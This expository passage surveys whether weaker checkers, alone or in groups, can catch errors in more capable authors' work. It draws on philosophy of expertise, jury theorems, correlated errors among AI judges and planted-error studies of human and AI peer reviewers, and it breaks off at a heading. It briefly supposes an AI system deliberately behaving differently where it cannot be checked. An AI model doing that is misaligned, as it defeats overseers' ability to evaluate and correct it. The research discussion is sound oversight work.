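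Most real judgements combine the two. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's review of an employee's code may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has hidden. The review can still be adequate if the manager has good grounds to think the employee is honest.

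Checkers who can't see deep errors can partly make up for this with evidence about the process that produced the work. If other people have eventually exposed the errors in an expert's earlier work, the checker can use that record to estimate how many remain in the new work. But the record won't show where they are, and an expert with good intentions can still make mistakes. An AI system's record on easy problems also may not predict how it does on hard ones. Carlsmith suggests testing this by training a system on the easiest physics problems and seeing how well it does on harder ones that researchers can still mark. The results would give them evidence about how it does on problems that are too hard for them to mark. This fails if the system deliberately behaves differently where nobody can check it.

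Carlsmith is also unsure how much extra help can improve people's judgement of the output itself. He imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, evaluating new research in string theory. He thinks they would be poorly placed to succeed, even if someone divided the task into many small questions and the workers could listen to AI systems debating the main considerations. Human string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman research. Carlsmith offers this as an intuition, not an experimental result, and he thinks that judging work at the level of the best human experts would be substantially easier. The workers in his example all lack the same knowledge, so recruiting more of them wouldn't supply it.

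## The case that groups can check what no member can

People who hold the third view accept much of what the doubters say about a reviewer working alone, but argue that many partial checks can together correct even a community's most capable members. Unlike Carlsmith's workers, the members of a scientific community have different gaps in their knowledge, so one may notice what another can't.

### Chains of overlapping competence

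The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of how this might work in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He noted that no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but that scientists can usually judge work in areas next to their own. An astronomer can judge some physics, a physicist some chemistry, and a chemist some medicine. The astronomer can't assess a medical paper, but a chain of people with overlapping competence connects the two fields, and each overlap keeps the standards on either side consistent. Everyone in the chain accepts most of science at second hand, relying on a mutual authority "established between scientists, not above them".

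Polanyi compared research to a jigsaw puzzle that several helpers must finish quickly. If each helper takes away a share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together. If each gets a copy of the whole set, the team will hardly outdo its best member. The helpers do well only if they work in sight of one another and can respond whenever someone fits a piece. Polanyi was describing discovery, but checking can work the same way. A statistician's doubt about a sample may prompt a biologist to ask where the animals came from, a question neither would have asked alone.

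Polanyi also described how physicists rejected a claim by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society. In 1947 Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

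So the physicists rejected the claim without finding the error, by comparing the result with everything else they believed. This kind of check can catch a very able author's mistake, but only when the mistake leads to a surprising conclusion. The check also causes false alarms, and Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time. He thought the risk worth taking because cranks and frauds would otherwise swamp the journals.

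*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), examines what any one person in such a community knows, using the example of a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or the community knows something that no member knows.

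Hardwig was much less hopeful about outsiders. A layperson may raise a devastating objection to an expert's view, but only someone with the expert's training can tell that it is devastating. The layperson can consult other experts, but would still be depending on experts. Hardwig therefore thought that laypeople should usually defer, accepting a claim because of who made it instead of checking it. Experts' peers are in a better position because they can test the arguments themselves.

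The 99-author paper shows that a group can produce work that no member could produce alone, but not how many errors the group caught. A few members drafted the paper and the whole team then met to argue about the analysis. That is a check, but Hardwig observed that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something seems "fishy". A community can know so much because its members trust one another, but that trust also leaves many claims unchecked. Polanyi's chains of overlapping expertise help only if they include someone who can judge the author's work. If an AI system exceeds every person in some specialty, the nearest competent people may be able to judge only the parts of its work that overlap with their own expertise.

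### What a novice can learn from other experts

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought that laypeople could do better than trust experts blindly. In *Experts* (2001), he considered a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. This novice has an advantage over someone checking a single author, because the novice knows from the disagreement that at least one expert is wrong, even before finding the error.

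Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what third parties think of the two experts' competence, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, but can sometimes judge how two experts respond to each other. According to Goldman, if one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages to answer in return, that is a fallible sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

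An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows that a drug company paid for a report has a reason to doubt it, even without understanding oncology. But a bias across a whole field is harder to notice, because the other experts the novice might consult share it.

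Goldman suspected that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000 an ordinary person couldn't have checked a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. An expert whose claims repeatedly turn out right has earned some trust on questions the novice can't yet check. This works better for eclipses than for a theory whose consequences nobody will observe for decades.

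Goldman's critics reply that using such evidence well also takes expertise. Someone who doesn't understand the subject may mistake a confident change of topic for a rebuttal. Like Carlsmith's evidence about process, Goldman's evidence doesn't show where the error is.

### How much an agreeing expert adds

The number of experts on each side matters less than it seems to. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and showed with a short piece of probability theory that their agreement adds nothing. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing it. Learning that both believe H multiplies the odds that H is true by

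[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first fraction is the evidence from the first expert. The second is what the second expert adds, given that the first believes H. Suppose each expert believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the novice starts with even odds. One expert's belief multiplies the odds by four, which makes H 80% likely. If the second expert comes to believe H independently, the odds are multiplied by four again, which makes H about 94% likely. If the second expert is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and H stays at 80%.

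Even a second expert who adopts the first expert's view only 80% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the view is true or false. The novice needs a second expert who would have had some chance of noticing if the first were wrong, for example by running a separate experiment or by listening to the first expert's reasons and looking hard for objections.

### Voting on a paper and pooling objections to it

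The Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, describes what happens when many people judge the same question. It assumes that the question has a right answer, that voters are right more than half the time on average, and that they err independently. A majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer together whenever at least six of them do, which has a probability of

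Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, or about 75%.

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 11. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more accurate if each is right more than half the time, but less accurate if each is right less than half the time. This matters when the author is far more capable than the checkers, because most of them may miss a subtle error and judge the work sound.

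The philosophers Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, used the theorem to argue that public review by many readers would sort papers by quality better than a journal's one to three referees do. They don't assume that researchers would spend more time reviewing, because public reviews would accumulate, whereas a journal considering a paper rejected elsewhere normally never sees the earlier reports. As an example, they describe "An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything", a 2007 paper by a physicist outside academia. Physicists discussed it on blogs and in further papers and came to agree that it was flawed. But Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for such reviewing is anecdotal, and readers may well ignore papers with less striking titles.

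Reviewers who can read one another's reports may stop judging independently. Condorcet's theorem favours keeping reviewers apart, while Polanyi's jigsaw example favours letting them see one another's work. Reviewers could get some of both benefits by writing their reports separately and discussing them afterwards.

A vote on quality is also a poor way to find errors. A survey in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that referees in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted. Suppose each checker has a 29% chance of noticing a particular error. A majority of eleven independent checkers would notice it only about 7% of the time, but at least one would notice it about 98% of the time. Collecting objections is therefore much better than counting votes, as long as somebody can recognise a good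 objection once it has been made.

How much pooling helps depends on whether the checkers miss the same errors. If a checker finds a given error with probability d, then n independent checkers all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, and the group's detection rate is one minus the average of that figure over all the errors. Compare two sets of errors, both with an average detection rate of 29% for a single checker:

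| Number of checkers | Every error has a 29% chance of detection | Half have a 58% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 46% |
| 10 | 97% | just under 50% |

In the second case, no number of checkers can find more than half of the errors. A study that tested checkers one at a time and reported only their average would not distinguish the two cases, even though the first supports the hopeful view of groups and the second supports Wentworth's doubts.

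Comparing checkers' lists gives us more information, but it can also mislead us. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, making a second, multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of marked fish in the second. The same method can estimate the number of errors from two checkers' lists. Suppose there are 100 errors and each checker finds 29. If all the errors are equally easy to find, the lists will have about 8.4 in common, and the estimate will be 29 × 29 / 8.4, or about 100. If half the errors are invisible to every checker and the rest are equally easy to find, the lists will have about 16.8 in common, and the estimate will be 50, which leaves out all the invisible errors. Ten checkers would find nearly 50 errors and think they were almost finished.

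Pooling also increases false alarms. If each of ten independent checkers wrongly objects to 10% of the sound claims, together they will object to about 65% of them. Somebody has to sort the good objections from the bad. That is easy when an objection comes with a failing test or a counterexample, but may be very hard when the objection is that an assumption seems doubtful.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

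*Correlated misses* are failures that checkers share, which make adding checkers less useful than if they failed independently. Researchers have measured shared errors most directly among AI judges, because they can give many models the same thousand questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes, a figure Gusev and Bernal Neira mention. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

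Kohli measured how strongly each pair of models' errors correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18,

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

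The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered little of the lost accuracy, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

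Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because "wrong" here means disagreeing with most people. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three sets of sentences. This suggests that people's errors are more varied than the models', but the comparison favours people because they also supplied the answer key.

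Newer models have replaced those that Kohli tested, and Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation measured on one model shows little about the next, but more capable models have not solved this problem so far. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In a larger test, ten weaker judges, made by giving each of five small models two different prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5.

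The weak and strong models also tended to make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. This is some evidence that less capable checkers can contribute to a group of more capable ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. An independent judge is useful only if it also has some ability, since even a coin toss is independent of the other judges.

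These correlations are large enough to matter for pooled checking. In the example where half the errors are invisible, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.41, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured. The correlation alone doesn't prove that there is a limit to what a group can find, because the same figure can arise when every error is findable but some are much harder to find than others. Adding checkers would then keep uncovering errors, but slowly. Hossain and colleagues, like Kohli, measured votes on short multiple-choice questions, whereas reviewers of a research paper have to find the errors for themselves.

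### Why members of a group would check honestly

A group also needs members who want to find the truth and are willing to share it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has compared scalable oversight with the history of science, in which societies repeatedly discovered truths that nobody had known. He describes four mechanisms behind this progress and suggests how developers might imitate each when training AI systems.

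The first mechanism is success or failure in the world, meaning whether an idea solves real problems or predicts the results of experiments. Developers already imitate this when they reward a model for code that passes its tests. But this mechanism gives people no reason to publish what they learn, and Hubinger notes that AI companies keep many of their discoveries to themselves. The second mechanism is peer review, in which researchers give one another status for work they judge to be good. Its counterpart in AI is training a model to satisfy a grader. Hubinger puts debate between AI systems in the same category because the debaters are trying to satisfy a judge.

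Hubinger's third mechanism is people who care about a problem, work on it for a long time and share what they find, including their failures. An AI developer could let a model think about a question for a long time and then train it on what it worked out. The fourth is markets, where investors can bet on good ideas early, so people are paid for those ideas before the results are in. Developers could similarly train models to forecast well, and could reward ideas that would change the forecasts.

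Hubinger doubts that peer review accounts for most good science. It works well in mathematics, where progress is easy to check, but several other sciences have had a replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Hubinger blames the pressure to please reviewers, which led researchers to try many analyses and report the ones that looked impressive. He thinks most good science comes from people acting in good faith rather than trying to write papers that reviewers will like.

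Several people who replied to Hubinger agreed from experience. One had watched colleagues become less honest over time, never writing anything literally false but leaving out awkward details and overselling their results. Another, after 23 years in research, thought the process was corrupting and the people were mostly good. A former business data analyst was shocked that the data behind journal articles were much less trustworthy than the figures company executives had relied on. These are anecdotes, but if they are typical, the scientific record partly reflects who chooses to become a scientist. A group of AI systems wouldn't acquire the good faith of human scientists just by copying their institutions.

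In another reply, someone asked how any of this would work in philosophy, where there are few experiments and little to bet on. If peer review is also weak, only good-faith work over a long time remains, and AI developers could rely on that only if their system were already honest and philosophically competent. A researcher who designs markets for AI mathematicians suggested that even a small supply of testable results might keep the other mechanisms reliable. Without any such results, the participants could settle on a consistent but false account and keep rewarding one another for it. The researcher had not yet tested this idea.

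## How many planted errors reviewers find

To tell whether a capability gap makes reviewers miss more errors, we need to know how many they miss when there is no gap. Medical editors have measured this since the 1990s by sending their usual referees papers with *planted errors*, mistakes added on purpose. These referees are mostly doctors and researchers, about as capable as the people who write for the journal.

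### Experiments at medical journals

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review*, took a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of these, 221 sent back a report. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, nobody commented on more than five, and 16% missed them all. Godlee and colleagues were testing whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

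In the same year, Baxt and colleagues described a similar experiment in *Who reviews the reviewers?* They wrote a report of an invented trial and planted ten major errors in it. Reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. This is a serious error to miss because most readers rely on a paper's conclusions.

Some reviewers are much better at finding planted errors than others. In the BMJ experiment, 16% of reviewers missed all eight weaknesses, but only about 10% would have done so if every reviewer had had the same one-in-four chance of mentioning each weakness. Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared the number of flaws that 124 reviewers reported in a fictitious paper with the ratings that editors had given their ordinary reviews. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated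 ones. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a much weaker predictor of the number of flaws reported. A reviewer's past reports can therefore help an editor judge how well that reviewer finds errors.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training helped the BMJ's reviewers find more errors. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published reports of randomised trials. They chose trials about ways of organising clinical work so that reviewers in any branch of medicine could judge them. About 600 reviewers took part. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. In a later analysis of this experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008)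 reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

Training helped a little. On the second paper, two or three months after the training, untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors on average, compared with 2.96 for those who attended the training day and 3.14 for those who studied at home. About six months later, on the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' first scores. Cochrane, which summarises medical research, has since reviewed ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors. Longer training may help more. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked better reviewing to extended study of epidemiology and statistics, although people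 who choose such study may differ from other reviewers in other ways.

The reviewers may also not have tried very hard. They were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis that includes this trial, they spent just under two hours on each paper, about half the median time reviewers reported in *Scientific sinkhole*.

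### The same errors in a more welcome paper

In all three papers, the error BMJ reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how researchers assigned participants to comparison groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it. This fits Wentworth's argument that checkers find the faults they know to look for, because anyone who reviews randomised trials knows to look at the randomisation. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

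But reviewers can also miss errors that they are able to see. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review*, wrote two versions of a report on an invented trial of antibiotics for patients having joint or spine surgery. One way of giving the antibiotics worked better than the other in the first version, and there was no difference in the second. The versions were otherwise identical, including five subtle errors. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that reviewers for two orthopaedic journals had agreed to receive a test paper during the year but did not know which paper it was.

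The 210 reviewers who replied found an average of 0.85 errors (17%) in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 (8%) in the version that reported a positive result. Reviewers also rated the positive version's methods higher, although the two methods sections were identical, and 97.3% recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0% for the other version.

Emerson and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to the two versions, so the groups should have been about equally capable. The positive result apparently made reviewers read less critically. A detection rate therefore depends partly on the reviewer's attitude to the paper, and researchers comparing strong and weak authors could mistake a change in attitude for an effect of the capability gap. Language may have a similar influence. Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, told Science News about an earlier experiment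 in which Scandinavian reviewers read a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the errors Riis had planted in it.

### Whether the counts understate what reviewers notice

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who received the BMJ paper with eight errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalls telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. Greenhalgh listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked. Greenhalgh suspects that many reviewers likewise wrote "a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and went back to work. Experimenters can count only the errors a reviewer writes down, which may be far fewer than the reviewer noticed.

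Schroter and colleagues acknowledged the same problem in their own trial. But stopping early makes sense only for reviewers who have already decided to reject the paper. Reviewers who did not reject the BMJ papers had every reason to list the faults that needed correcting, yet fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation in each paper, and they reported fewer errors overall than reviewers who recommended rejection. The orthopaedic reviewers are an even clearer case. Nearly all who read the positive version wanted the journal to publish it, and they found less than half an error each on average. Greenhalgh's objection means that the true detection rates are higher than the published ones, but it can't explain most of the errors these reviewers missed.

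Greenhalgh also thinks reviewers should be measured by how well they interpret and judge a paper, not by how many errors they spot. The BMJ's reviewers did better by that standard. On the second paper, the untrained reviewers found fewer than a quarter of the major errors, but 76% of them recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right advice. This supports the hopeful view of checking, because a reviewer can reach the right decision without finding every error.

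However, that success depended on how many major errors the papers contained. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of noticing each major error will notice at least one of nine about 96% of the time. The chance is only 30% if the paper contains one major error, which is the usual situation for someone checking the work of a very capable and careful author.

### Planted errors and natural ones

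Errors that experimenters plant may be easier or harder to find than those authors make by accident. BMJ reviewers would not normally receive papers with nine major faults. Some of them searched the literature, found the published originals, and either assumed the papers must be good or realised someone had corrupted them and looked harder. Authors also haven't had a chance to catch planted errors by rereading their work, so detection rates for these errors may overstate how many accidental errors reviewers would find. But experimenters can also choose errors they expect reviewers to miss.

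Rather than planting errors, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, used a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure that already contained dozens of discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that could not both be true. For example, it reported a share of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. It also reported that a measurement fell from 1546 to 1539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. The stem cell study had passed peer review and, after critics complained, a second examination by the journal and its statisticians.

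Cole and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. There were 39, including two that the researchers learned of only from participants. The participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. 82% of participants missed even the most commonly noticed one. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient had a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

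The detection rate of under 5% isn't directly comparable with the roughly 30% at the BMJ, because half of the participants were medical students and the median recorded time was only 20 minutes. But participants who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Across all participants, the correlation of discrepancies found with publications was just 0.13, and with time spent it was 0.22.

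Inattention seems to explain the missed discrepancies better than a lack of specialist knowledge, since subtraction was enough to expose some of them. Only 30% of participants later said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had been comparing the treatment groups or thinking about the conclusions, which is how people ordinarily read a paper. Optimists are right that each of these errors is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but readers first have to think of checking the numbers.

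### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough to test on hundreds of planted errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, alter papers from a leading machine learning conference so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held, which produced 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then listed the passages they thought most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, but its first ten choices included the right passage only 39.1% of the time, and its first three 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, at 19.8% with ten choices. Because these two models also wrote the errors, their results show roughly how well an AI system checks the work of its equals.

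Systems tested in 2026 scored higher, though on different papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Litvak also cites an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues across eight subject areas, where the best arrangement of AI reviewers found 71.6% of the errors.

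These rates are more than twice those of the BMJ's reviewers, but they don't show that AI systems are twice as good, because the two groups read different papers with different errors. The models did so well on Litvak's first set of errors that it was useless for comparing them, so Litvak made the errors harder. The same systems would have scored higher on an easier set. Litvak also used an AI model to match comments to planted errors, and checked only some of the results by hand.

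In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and classified them by type and by how obvious they were. Among the numerical errors, a subtle one changed the second decimal place of a figure between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100%. Other errors concerned the mathematics or misreported a cited paper, and a "general" group ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the text. Almost every system found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. The table gives detection rates on the astrophysics papers for four systems that worked from essentially the same detailed instructions.

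| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools (Claude Code) | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Claude Code found more errors in numbers and mathematics than the same model without tools, because it could write and run programs to check them. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, combines models from three companies and always retrieves the cited papers. Retrieving the papers gave it a large lead on citation errors in astrophysics, where a reviewer without the cited paper usually can't tell that the author has misreported it. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors, while three systems that did not have to fetch the papers found between 58%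 and 60%, apparently because the models already knew that literature. A reviewer can therefore detect a misreported citation either by knowing the field or by having the source.

The instructions also affected how many errors some models found. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the astrophysics errors, compared with 53% when it had the detailed instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% and 37%, and GPT-5.5 found about 61% either way. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models found few flaws when asked to review a paper and more when asked specifically to find errors. Greenhalgh's complaint about the BMJ experiment therefore applies to models too, since a general report can omit errors that the reviewer is able to find.

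Training a model on human reviews does not ensure that it can find errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences. It found almost none of the planted errors, even in machine learning papers. The model's small size may explain this result, but human reviews are also a poor guide to errors that human reviewers usually miss.

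### How many of the objections are wrong

The experiments at medical journals report detection rates but not false alarm rates. This omission matters more for AI reviewers, which can produce almost unlimited objections.

*FLAWS* tested models only on papers that each contained one planted error, and the models had to name suspicious passages. If GPT-5 always named ten passages, a person would have to read about 26 passages for every planted error found. In Litvak's experiment, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it found. With extended reasoning switched off, it made 704 comments and found five fewer errors. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right. Some probably were, because the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak warns that such models often raise illogical or imaginary problems. The systems that found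 the most errors generally made the most comments, so part of their advantage may come from objecting to more things.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives by having every system review an unaltered copy of each paper. Of the eleven earlier AI review systems and benchmarks they list, only one fully included such a test. Most systems in their own experiment had a false positive rate below 10%, and the false positives came mainly from objections to the mathematics. This is encouraging, but they counted only clear claims of error, which excluded vague doubts that could also waste an author's time. A panel of AI models, using computer algebra and short programs, decided which objections were wrong, and this procedure was compared with a human's judgement on only one paper.

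### Errors that every system missed

Litvak's experiment also gives some support to the idea that groups of reviewers catch more errors than individuals. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors alone, all the general-purpose models together found 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times uncovered nothing new. The gain came from combining different systems, as one would expect if each system keeps missing the same errors but the others miss only some of them.

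All seven remaining errors were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted something the reader needed. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and the information about whether they had registered their plans in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No system raised this concern. A reviewer can notice a missing statement only by knowing that it should be there, whereas a false number is visible on the page. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but no human reviewers took part.

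## Whether junior reviewers, lay people and auditors detect less

The reviewers who missed about 70% of the major errors in the BMJ's test papers were roughly as capable as the people who write for the journal. If a capability gap makes checkers miss more, junior reviewers should do worse than senior ones, and lay people worse still. Researchers have tested both predictions, though seldom by counting errors. Financial auditing provides another kind of evidence, because auditors routinely have to approve specialists' figures.

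### Seniority and training

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tried to predict who would review well from the kind of facts listed on a CV. They surveyed 306 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their training and careers, and compared the answers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews over four years. The journal's editors rate every review from 1 to 5, where 3 is satisfactory. The reviewers don't know who wrote the papers.

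In Callaham and Tercier's study, academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project made no significant difference to review quality. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their medical training did slightly better than their seniors. Their odds of writing an acceptable review were 1.66 times as high, but because 93% of all the reviews were acceptable, that would raise a reviewer's chance only from 93% to about 96%. It is also unclear whether youth itself was responsible. The abstract lists it among the predictors that remained significant after adjusting for reviewers' other characteristics, but the detailed account of that analysis doesn't. In that account, the reviewers who did better were those who worked in university hospitals, had assessed grant applications or sat on editorial boards.

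Even taken together, these facts were nearly useless for choosing reviewers. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a statistical model that used everything in the survey would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question, none of which found that senior people reviewed better. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Stossel (1985) found that high-ranking reviewers with a reputation as leaders were least likely to write good reviews and refused the most invitations. Kliewer and colleagues (2005) found that ratings of review quality at a radiology journal fell with reviewers' age, most sharply at about 60, and had no significant link with rank. Black and colleagues (1998) studied reviews of 420 papers at the BMJ. Reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or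 statistics did better, but age and training explained only 2% of the variation in quality, and the time reviewers spent did not predict it.

Evans and colleagues (1993) reported by far the largest differences. Among 201 reviewers, those who were under 40, worked at a leading institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for those with none of these characteristics. Only 4% of the reviewers had all four. Editors may also choose acquaintances because they already know them to be good reviewers, or may rate acquaintances more kindly.

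All these researchers relied on editors' opinions of the reviews, which only partly reflect error detection. In Callaham's 1998 experiment, which used the same rating scale, the ratings accounted for little more than a quarter of the variation in how many planted flaws reviewers found. Senior reviewers could be somewhat better at finding errors and still get lower ratings, for example because they write shorter reports. The study of discrepancies in the stem cell paper counted errors instead, and readers who had published more did only slightly better.

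A more serious limit is that nearly everyone in these studies was qualified to review. The *Annals* stops using reviewers who regularly score 1 or 2, and the reviewers surveyed had finished their residency nearly 16 years earlier on average. Editors also chose reviewers partly for how well their expertise matched the paper. A junior specialist in cardiac arrest may face no capability gap when reviewing a paper on that subject, while an eminent toxicologist might face a considerable one.

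This may explain why Boudreau, after reviewing 52 experiments on peer review, concluded that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewer is and what the reviewer knows. Boudreau argues that the expertise relevant to new research is narrow, so this conclusion need not contradict Callaham and Tercier. Researchers whose training looks similar may have spent years on different methods and data, and they notice different things in the same paper. Rank is too crude to measure these differences, so we can learn little about the effect of a gap in ability between reviewer and author from the fact that rank doesn't predict good reviewing.

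### Novices at a machine learning conference

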